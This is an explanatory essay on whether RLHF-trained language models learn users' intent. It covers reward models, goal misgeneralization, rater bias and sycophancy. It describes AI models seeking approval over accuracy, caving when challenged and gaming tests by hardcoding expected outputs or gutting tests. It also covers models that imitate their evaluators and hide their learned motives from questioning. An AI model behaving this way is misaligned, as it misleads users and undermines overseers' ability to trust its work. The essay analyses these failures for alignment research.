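# Whether models trained on human feedback learn to do what the user means

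## How training on human ratings works, and why it does not settle what the model learns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a language model, a program that continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. People called raters score or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training shifts the first model toward answers that the second one scores highly. Developers use RLHF because they want models that do what users ask, but it directly rewards answers that a rater would prefer, and the rater is usually not the user who makes the request. It is an open question whether a model trained this way comes to aim at what the user meant or at something else that would have earned equally good ratings.

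### From predicting text to answering requests

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that it predicts each next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to help anyone. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, responded to a request in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece with three more story assignments, which is a plausible way for a webpage to continue.

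The standard historical example of the next stage is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Researchers had already used human feedback to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and then models that summarize text. OpenAI extended the method to almost any written request, training InstructGPT in three steps.

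Raters first wrote demonstrations, the answers they thought the model should give, for about 13,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, which means they trained it further on this small, chosen set of examples. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt from best to worst. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

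From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the answer the rater preferred, and *y_l* is the one the rater rejected. *D* is the collection of all human comparisons, and *E* is the average over it. *r_θ*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *θ* is the set of parameters that training adjusts. *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the rater prefers *y_w*. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs in a ranking, and the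 minus sign makes the loss small when the model confidently predicts the rater's choice.

If the reward model scores both answers equally, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the rater's actual choice, and that pair contributes about 0.69 to the average loss. If the answer the rater chose scores two points higher than the other, the probability rises to 0.88 and the contribution falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the contribution is 2.13. Only the difference between the scores matters. Nothing in the formula refers to the user, and the only evidence about what makes an answer good is which one the rater picked.

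In the last step, reinforcement learning, people drop out. The model answers one of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm named PPO changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

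The fraction is the answer's probability under the model in training (*π*^RL) divided by its probability under the model that had only imitated demonstrations (*π*^SFT). The coefficient *β*, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 0.02, controls the strength of the penalty for drifting from that earlier model. The penalty is there because a model trained hard enough to raise its reward score finds answers that the reward model overrates. Training for the final version of InstructGPT also included some ordinary pretraining, to preserve abilities that the other updates eroded.

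### Instructions to the raters

The user's intent, meaning what the user wanted to bring about with the request, enters this pipeline mainly through the raters' judgment. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Ouyang and colleagues asked the raters to infer as best they could what the prompt's writer intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They also asked raters to consider "implicit intentions", such as wanting an answer that is truthful and not biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. The guide for the final evaluations defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention, and gave the example of answering the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it".

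So the stated target was the user's intent. But the instructions changed in one important way. Raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and below them in the final evaluations.

In Ouyang and colleagues' study, raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. When two raters disagree about which answer would serve a user better, at most one can be right, and because of cost, only one rater judged most comparisons. The reward model predicted the choices of the raters it had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time, so it captured something the raters shared and not just individual quirks, though raters can also share a misreading. The paper acknowledges that what a user intended could differ from what a rater inferred from the prompt without knowing its source or what the answer was for.

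InstructGPT's developers also suspect that the model learned to hedge from its raters' judgments. The instructions encouraged raters to reward epistemic humility, and the model sometimes hedged on questions that have a plain answer. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

The method did succeed when judged by what raters liked, the measure also used in training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and people who had supplied no training data preferred them at about the same rate.

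### How post-training had changed by 2026

Developers now call everything that follows pretraining "post-training". In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) says it went in 18 months from a fairly lightweight process to the main source of progress in frontier models. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes a typical recipe, which combines fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences and training on automatically checked rewards, over many rounds.

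AI systems and programs now do much of the scoring that people once did. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which an AI system supplies the preference labels, sometimes guided by written principles. In other methods it describes, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code runs. For open-ended tasks with no answer key, developers may write a list of explicit criteria, called a rubric, and have an AI judge score the response on each one.

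Written principles have also made developers' aims more explicit. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, lists "faithfulness to human intent" among the five values around which the company has reorganized the Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling this value the foundation of its approach. The Spec describes OpenAI's aims, and the company said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised version, according to a Reuters report that 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) relayed in Chinese.

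These changes alter where the score comes from, but the score can still differ from what the user meant. When OpenAI had an AI system rank answers by the Model Spec and compared its rankings with those of members of the public, the two agreed about 80% of the time. But the company noted that the ranking model had itself been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as strongly dependent on the quality of the judge. Automatic checks are more reliable where they exist, but a program can pass its tests and still lack something the user wanted that the tests don't cover.

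### More than one goal fits the same training data

Even if every score were correct, training would not settle which goal the model learns, because any training set is finite and its scores would fit more than one goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simple video game, CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward, of 10, so the feedback matches exactly what the designers want. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin during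 training, and was apparently easier to learn.

In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its abilities on inputs unlike those it trained on but behaves as though it were pursuing an unintended goal, even though the feedback in training was correct (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). "Goal" here means a task that the model's behaviour consistently accomplishes, without assuming that the model represents the goal internally or desires anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the goal that people give the system is itself a poor stand-in for what they want. Both can happen in training on human ratings, since a rater can misspecify the goal by rewarding a persuasive falsehood, and a model can still learn the wrong goal from flawless ratings.

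It can be hard to tell whether a model has misgeneralized or has learned what its raters rewarded. Shah and colleagues offer InstructGPT as a possible case of misgeneralization, because it gave detailed advice on shoplifting after training that was meant to make it harmless. But they point out that the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first. If the raters preferred such answers, training rewarded the model for giving them.

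Language models show the same ambiguity in controlled experiments. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model on the same statements of preference among cheeses, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning data fitted both values, so which one each copy learned depended on the earlier documents.

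*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly such earlier training holds. The researchers trained one model on documents about dispatchers who obeyed a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximized profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples of choosing crews for fictional trading ships, in which both motives led to the same choice. On new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut those figures to 13% and 46%. The charter model trained with the replacements mostly chose profit, but in ordinary conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as the one trained without them, so asking the models about their motives would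 not have exposed the difference.

The deciding factor in what large commercial models learn is less clear. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such earlier documents tended to disappear after its model went through post-training for reasoning.

In a mathematical treatment of the problem, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the model could fit the data by predicting either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These two policies give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method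 that depends only on behaviour and does not favour any among equally capable models may produce one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that is optimal by the training score imitates the evaluator.

The proofs assume models that choose optimally in every situation, which no real network does. Real training also favours some models over others that score equally well, which could help the intended goal as easily as hurt it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the model learns the intended goal, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong.

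Better data can sometimes distinguish the intended goal from others that fit the training data equally well. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. The agent was still rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it was, so the extra levels favored the right goal. Human ratings don't guarantee this, because when pleasing the rater and serving the user require different responses, the rater prefers something other than what the user meant, and training on that rating rewards the wrong goal. More careful raters make such cases rarer, and where raters judge correctly, more varied data can still rule out many other mistaken goals.

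On most everyday requests, at least three goals would lead a model to give much the same answer, and so to earn much the same rating. An approval-seeking model has learned to produce whatever the rater would score highly. Shah and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a coding model that aims to get people to click "merge" on its work. An intent-following model has learned to do what the user meant, including meeting unstated purposes and standards, even where a rater would not notice or reward it. A goodness-tracking model has learned to do what is in fact best, whatever the user or the rater thinks. OpenAI explicitly declines to set its models a goal of that kind in *our approach to the model spec*, which describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

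## What it is to mean something by a request

A model can follow a user's intent only if the user meant something fairly definite, and the words of a request rarely specify it fully. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes a user who writes "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The desktop is now clean, but the assistant has plainly misunderstood the request. Philosophers of language studied the gap between words and what people mean by them long before such assistants existed, and their account applies to requests with few changes.

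### Saying and meaning

In *Meaning* (1957), the British philosopher Paul Grice proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance when they intend it to affect an audience partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. A policeman who waves at a car to stop it means something by the wave, because it works only if the driver sees that he wants the car to stop. If he stood in the car's way instead, he would mean nothing by standing there, since the driver would have to stop anyway. A typed request, like the wave, depends on its reader recognizing what the writer wants.

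The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) sets out the more exact definition that Grice later gave for requests. A speaker means that *p* should come about if the speaker intends the listener to think that the speaker intends *p*, and intends the listener to adopt *p* as its own intention, partly for that reason. The definition doesn't specify *p*, and the listener has to work it out from more than the words.

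*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) distinguishes what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates. What a speaker says stays close to the conventional meaning of the words. An implicature is something further that the listener must assume the speaker thinks for the remark to make sense as a contribution to the conversation. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought it was shut, so the driver can infer that it is, or at least may be, open.

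This inference rests on what Grice called the cooperative principle, the expectation that people contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Its more specific maxims are to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to say only what you believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. Grice thought that similar expectations govern practical help. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

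A listener works out an implicature from the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties share all of these. Context and purpose can also settle what an ambiguous word means. In Grice's example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump.

People usually understand each other immediately, without noticing any reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a problem for Grice's theory of meaning. His condition on implicature is easier to meet, because a listener may grasp an implicature intuitively as long as an argument could replace the intuition. His account of implicature can therefore serve as a standard for judging how well a language model has interpreted a request, whatever computation the model performs.

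### The layers of a request

Suppose a user maintains the checkout code of an online shop. The code has tests, which are short programs that run it and compare the result with an expected answer. Three of them have started to fail, and the user tells a coding assistant to "make the failing tests pass".

Any change that makes the three tests pass satisfies the literal wording. The assistant could repair the checkout code, add lines to it that detect the tests' inputs and return the expected answers, or rewrite the tests so that they check nothing.

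The user's immediate want is code that calculates the right totals, with the tests passing because it does. The final purpose is to charge customers correctly and perhaps to release a new version on Friday. The user also expects, without saying so, that the assistant will leave sound tests alone, avoid breaking other features, not rewrite the whole program to fix one line, and report honestly if it cannot find the fault. The user may never have put these standards into words, but would recognize a breach of them immediately.

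Developers make some of the same distinctions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company intends its Claude models to have, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. OpenAI expects its models, when they work as agents, to fill in details that instructions leave out while controlling real-world side effects.

Grice's pattern of inference leads from the literal wording to what the user immediately wants. The user has asked for passing tests, and nothing suggests that they are being uncooperative. Passing tests are useful to them mainly as a sign that the code works. If they had only wanted to be rid of the failures, they could have deleted the tests themselves in seconds. The request makes sense if they want the fault repaired, they can expect the assistant to see this, and they have done nothing to block the conclusion.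 As with any conversational implicature, the user could cancel this one, for example by adding that any trick will do because they only need a screenshot for a slide.

It is harder to say whether the user's final purpose is part of what the request means. Grice held that an utterance's meaning depends only on the speaker's primary intention, not on further effects the speaker hopes will follow. If a user who says "make the failing tests pass" expects the repair to allow a Friday release, and the release to please a manager, then on this view pleasing the manager is not part of what the request means.

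Intent, meaning what the user meant to bring about by the request, is wider than this. It has to include the purpose, because the purpose helps decide between ways of doing the task. A quick patch that makes the tests pass but miscalculates tax for foreign customers would defeat that purpose. But including the purpose doesn't entitle the assistant to pursue it by any means. An assistant that decided another payment company would serve customers better, and switched the shop over, would be acting on the user's purpose in a way the user hadn't asked for. Grice makes a related point about two people mending a car together. They share the immediate aim of getting it to run, but their ultimate aims may be independent or even conflict, since each may want to drive off and leave the other stranded.

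An unstated purpose also differs from a hidden one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer in which Alice sings raucously to make Bob leave the room. She wants Bob to leave partly because he recognizes that she wants him to, but she also wants him to think she is relying on the noise alone. Schiffer concluded that Alice does not mean that Bob should leave, because the intentions that make up a speaker's meaning must all be out in the open. On this view, a purpose that a user conceals from the assistant is not part of what the user means by the request, even though the user intends to achieve it.

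### Which of a person's wants count as intent

A user has many attitudes besides intentions, and a developer could build a model around any of them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets. The table applies them to the failing tests.

| Target | What the assistant does, in Gabriel's definition | With the failing tests | Relation to intent |
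|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user instructs it to do | Makes any change that turns the tests green | Evidence of intent |
| Expressed intentions | What the user intends it to do | Repairs the fault and leaves sound tests alone | Intent itself |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour reveals they prefer | Supplies the kind of fix this user has usually accepted | Evidence of intent |
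| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | May drop the feature, if the user would do so on learning what it costs | Can differ from intent |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for the user | May urge an exhausted user to stop for the night | Can differ from intent |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | May decline, if the shop cheats its customers | Can differ from intent |

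Almost nobody argues that models should follow instructions literally. Gabriel cites King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and an agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Following intentions avoids such failures but requires much more knowledge. Gabriel suggests that an assistant might need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give terms their implied meaning. Some requests also refer to other targets on the list. An assistant told to "do what is best for everyone" needs some grasp of what is good for people to carry out the intention.

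Revealed preferences can be inferred from data about what people do, but many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and a person's record contains little about rare situations such as emergencies. People also make choices that harm them, or come to want less because they have had to live with less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the everyday example of someone who clicks a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. For an intent-following model, the user's past behaviour is useful evidence of what they mean now, but it can mislead. For example, someone who has accepted three hasty patches this month may have done so only because they were in a hurry.

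Informed preferences are free of errors of fact and reasoning, but Gabriel points out that a fully informed and consistent person can still want to harm themselves or others. An account based on well-being guards against self-harm, but theft might serve a person's interests and still be wrong.

Gabriel ultimately favours moral principles that combine some user direction with objective limits, because intentions can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. This conclusion is about what developers ought to aim for. It is easier to consider separately whether training actually produces a model that aims at the user's intentions.

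### Trying to do what the user wants

An assistant can mean well and still misunderstand the user, so defining intent does not settle what it means for a model to follow it. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers the assistant's motives but not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant that knew more about H would make fewer mistakes without being any more aligned.

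Christiano gives the example of an assistant that goes to the shop to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. Whether the assistant is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how the phrase is read. On the *de dicto* reading (Latin for "about what is said"), the phrase means that the assistant is trying to do whatever H wants, which is true. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), it means that the assistant is trying to get the particular thing H wants, oranges, which is false. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, partly because the *de re* reading would bring in a range of problems about knowledge that seemed less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

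The distinction applies to the checkout code. If the user wants the program to round only the final total, an assistant that misreads the request and makes it round the price of every item may still be following the user's intent *de dicto*. An assistant with a fixed drive to produce thorough, correct code will give this user what they want today, but it may carry on repairing the feature after the user has decided to scrap it. The two assistants respond differently to new information. The kind Christiano describes would change what it does, as when it returns the apples after learning that the user wanted oranges.

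A single wrong answer is weak evidence about what a model has learned to aim at, because the model may simply have lacked some fact about the user.

Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because of the word "trying". Christiano argues that it would be a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective that training optimized, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness but humans are not motivated to maximize it. The CoinRun agent is a smaller example, since training rewarded it only for coins but it learned to run to the right. Christiano considers "what H wants" the more problematic half of the definition.

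Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, questioned this half in the comments. Suppose H is mistaken about their own values and therefore wants A to do something harmful. A would count as aligned on Christiano's definition, but not on an older one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had applied the word to systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. Doing what H wants seemed to Dai to be a moderate degree of alignment, and satisfying H's true values a much higher one.

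Christiano answered that the disagreement was mostly about wording. He meant "want" to refer to an idealization that is hard to define, rather than to some narrow desire, so he thought adding "true" to "values" changed only the emphasis. Dai replied that most people use both "want" and "values" for someone's current understanding of what they want, and would keep misreading the definition. In a separate comment, a reader asked how Christiano would define the idealization. One earlier proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, uses what a person would want if they had unlimited intelligence, unlimited time to reason and complete information.

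Whether intent-following is a separate goal depends partly on how far the user's wants are idealized. With no idealization, the user's intent includes only what was in their mind as they typed, which excludes most unstated standards. With unlimited idealization, it could become something the user would not recognize. Given perfect information and a thousand years to think, the owner of the checkout code might want to close the shop, but an assistant that closed it would not be following the request. Intent therefore has to be limited to the purposes the user had and the standards they would readily acknowledge as their own, which is far less than everything they might come to want. That boundary is vague, and it is hardest to apply to work the user cannot judge.

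### Inferring intent with Bayes' rule

Grice described the listener's reasoning in words, and later researchers gave it a mathematical form. Let *r* be the request and *i* a possible intent behind it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each intent once the listener has read the request:

$$P(i \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid i)\,P(i)}{\sum_{j} P(r \mid j)\,P(j)}$$

The prior, *P*(*i*), is how probable the intent was before the request arrived, given everything else the listener knows. The likelihood, *P*(*r* | *i*), is the probability that someone with that intent would have chosen those words. The denominator sums over all the candidate intents, so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

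A listener can estimate the likelihood by imagining itself as the speaker. The artificial agents in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) do this. Each agent has a policy for choosing an instruction for a given goal, and it runs the same policy in reverse to infer the probable goal behind an instruction it receives.

Take two honest readings of "make the failing tests pass". On the first, the code contains a fault and the user wants it repaired. On the second, the user has deliberately changed how the shop calculates discounts, the tests still expect the old figures, and the user wants them brought up to date. The wording fits both equally well. Suppose that a user with either intent would choose these words three times in ten. If failing tests indicate faulty code in nine cases out of ten, then

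$$P(\text{repair the code} \mid r) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

Now suppose the assistant looks at the project's history. Yesterday the user raised the discount from 10% to 15%, with a note explaining why, and all three failing tests expect 10%. This lowers the prior for faulty code to, say, 0.2. The calculation becomes 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24) = 0.2, so the assistant should probably edit the tests. The likelihoods cancel in both cases, so the choice between the readings depends only on the prior. The same request can therefore call for opposite actions, and a rule such as "never touch the tests" would serve the second user badly.

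Wording matters when it is more likely under some candidate intents than others. A user who only wanted the failures to disappear would more naturally have written "skip the failing tests" or "delete them". If such a user would choose the actual words only three times in a hundred, a listener who began by thinking this intent and a wish for repair equally likely would end up giving repair a probability of about 0.91.

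The Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models of how people interpret language, includes this comparison with what the speaker could have said instead. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains that the listener imagines a speaker who chooses words to be informative, and that this speaker in turn imagines a literal listener who takes words at face value. Without the literal listener, the speaker and listener would have to keep imagining each other without end.

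*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through a standard example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use one word to pick out an object, and says "blue". A literal listener would give each of the two blue objects a probability of one half. But a speaker who wanted the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. If speakers choose each word in proportion to how well it would guide the literal listener, someone who wants the circle says "blue" one time in three, and someone who wants the blue square says it one time in two. A listener with no prior preference therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. If the listener already thought the circle twice as likely as the blue square, and the speaker's habits stayed the same, the circle would be more likely, with a probability of 0.57.

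A person's actions are also evidence of what they mean by a request. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their instructions. For each possible goal, a language model estimates how likely the person would be to give that instruction, and a planning algorithm estimates how likely they would be to act as they did. CLIPS identified people's goals much more accurately than GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, and than systems that took instructions literally or used actions alone. Its inferences also correlated strongly with those of human judges.

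Bayes' rule gives the assistant a probability for each thing the user might have meant, but the assistant still has to choose what to do. Acting on the most probable intent is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm. When an action is hard to undo, as with the deleted desktop files, even a small chance of misreading the request may be a reason to check with the user first.

### Consistency across paraphrases

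Testing whether a model infers intent is hard because a good answer might come from understanding the user or from recognizing familiar wording. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) proposes a definition that doesn't require judging the answers. Under this definition, a model comprehends intent if it gives the same distribution of responses to any two prompts with the same intent, and different distributions to any two with different intents.

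To measure this, they divide the variation in a model's numerical answers, *v*, into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I\big(E[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{E_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{phrasing}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{remainder}} = 1$$

Here *I* is the intent and *p* is a prompt that expresses it. The first term is how much the average answer changes when the intent changes. The second is how much it changes between phrasings of the same intent. The third is the variation that remains when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. The researchers scale the answers so the total is 1. A model that tracks intent should have a large first term and a second term near zero.

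Kunievsky and Evans had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 24 estimation tasks on subjects such as travel, health and personal finance, with 12 intents for each. They produced ten paraphrases per task by translating prompts through a series of languages and back into English, and collected about 1.77 million answers from five open Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Changes of intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models' answers and around 50% in the three larger models' answers. The larger models also reacted more to changes in phrasing, which should not have affected their answers.

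The measure detects when an assistant responds to the wording of a request rather than its meaning, for example by repairing the code when the user writes "make the failing tests pass" but deleting the tests when they write "get the tests green". But an assistant can be consistent without understanding what the user meant. One that deleted the tests under every phrasing, and did something different for every other request, would satisfy both conditions. Similarly, because of the scaling in the experiment, a model that multiplied all its estimates by ten would get the same score. Kunievsky and Evans say that they measure consistency, not correctness, and offer the measure as a complement to tests of accuracy.

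The definition also assigns exactly one intent to each prompt, so it cannot represent two users who type identical text with different purposes. The discount example is such a case, unless the project's history is part of the prompt. And because the definition defines an intent by the responses the user wants, it can treat questions that the person asking would consider different as the same intent. For example, asking whether a fair coin will land heads and asking whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive count as the same intent if both call for an even split between "1" and "0".

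In the experiment, the researchers changed the intent by changing a detail in the prompt, such as the income in a question about tax. The models could therefore find everything that distinguished one intent from another in the text. The researchers did not vary final purposes or unstated standards, which a user leaves out because a cooperative listener would supply them.

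## How following intent differs from seeking approval and from doing good

An answer to a request can be scored on the rating it would get, on how well it satisfies what the user meant, and on how good it is overall, counting everyone it affects. An approval-seeking model gives the answer that would be rated highest, an intent-following model gives the one that best satisfies what the user meant, and a goodness-tracking model gives the one that is best overall. Only requests where these are not all the same answer can distinguish the models.

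### What separates the scores

Ratings differ from what users intend mainly because raters see only part of the result and are usually not the users. A rater reads an answer, and perhaps tries it out briefly, but rates it before the code has run for a month or a bank has seen the business plan. Raters find it even harder to judge effects on other people. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to mark potentially harmful answers, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers.

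Better rating cannot make following intent the same as doing good, because users can want something unwise or something that benefits them at other people's expense. Even a fully informed rater who scored answers only by what the user meant would give top marks to one that carried out a selfish request well. A developer can tell raters to mark such answers down, but the ratings then reward doing good rather than following intent.

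### Four cases

The table gives four requests on which the scores disagree, and what each kind of model would do.

| Request | Approval-seeking model | Intent-following model | Goodness-tracking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants code that calculates refunds correctly. The rater's quick tests miss a flaw. | Writes code that passes the tests a rater would try | Looks for the flaw, then repairs or reports it | Does the same |
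| A user asks for an honest review of a weak plan to open a café. The rater likes encouragement. | Praises the plan, with a few minor criticisms to make the praise look considered | Explains that the expected sales won't cover the rent | Explains this, and may urge the user not to sign the lease |
| A user asks a factual question. The rater believes the true answer is false. | Gives the answer the rater believes, or a vague one | Gives the true answer, with evidence the user can check | Usually does the same |
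| A user wants a message persuading a colleague to swap shifts, without mentioning that the new shift usually overruns. | Writes it if the rater looks only at helpfulness, and softens it if the rater penalizes unfairness | Writes a persuasive message that leaves out the overrun | Mentions the overrun, or declines |

In the code case, the approval-seeking model has an incentive to leave the flaw in only when repairing it would make the answer look worse to the rater, for example because the code would get longer or the model would have to state that part of the task is unfinished. If the repair did not affect the rater's approval, the model would be indifferent between fixing the flaw and leaving it.

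In the café case, approval depends on who rates the review. An outsider who notices the word "honest" may reward criticism that would annoy the user. An approval-seeking model that could tell which kind of rater it had would review the same plan differently for each, but an intent-following model would not.

Only the request about shifts clearly separates intent from goodness. A model that follows intent considers the colleague only as much as the user does, and the user may care because they have to keep working together. In the other three cases, what the user meant and what is best are nearly the same. Most of the experiments below resemble those three cases, so they can provide evidence of approval-seeking but little evidence about whether a model that resists it is following intent or doing what is best. Intent and goodness conflict more sharply in requests meant to do serious harm,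 which a later section covers.

### Where the goals coincide

If the café's owner wants only praise, says so, and also rates the answers, a warm answer will get the highest rating and best match the owner's intent. Only a model that aims to do good would bring up the rent.

When a user says "do whatever is best", the request itself refers to what is best, so a model that follows intent and a model that tries to do good may act identically, though for different reasons. If the user changes their mind an hour later and asks for something worse, the first model complies, while the second continues to do what is best. Users also usually mean "best" narrowly. Someone who says it about a function in a program is asking for the best function, not for whatever is best for the world.

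Sycophancy means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their purpose. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, since the user may be right or may have wanted support. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. A model that agrees too readily may be seeking approval, but since some users do want praise, it may also have misjudged what this one wanted. Or it may have picked up an agreeable manner from the text it learned to imitate.

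Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, address part of this problem by counting agreement against a model only when the user's claim called for correction. An AI grader first judges whether the claim is, for example, valid, contested or refuted, and then whether the response challenges it. But the standard is whether the claim deserves agreement, regardless of whether the user wanted it, so a model could still fail for giving reassurance the user had explicitly asked for.

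A clearer test of approval-seeking would use a user who has plainly asked for the truth and a rater who would prefer something else.

### Whether raters reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the standard early study, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback, on four tasks. The assistants gave more favourable feedback on a poem or argument when the user claimed to like it. They often gave up correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly.

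To find out whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these differences which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

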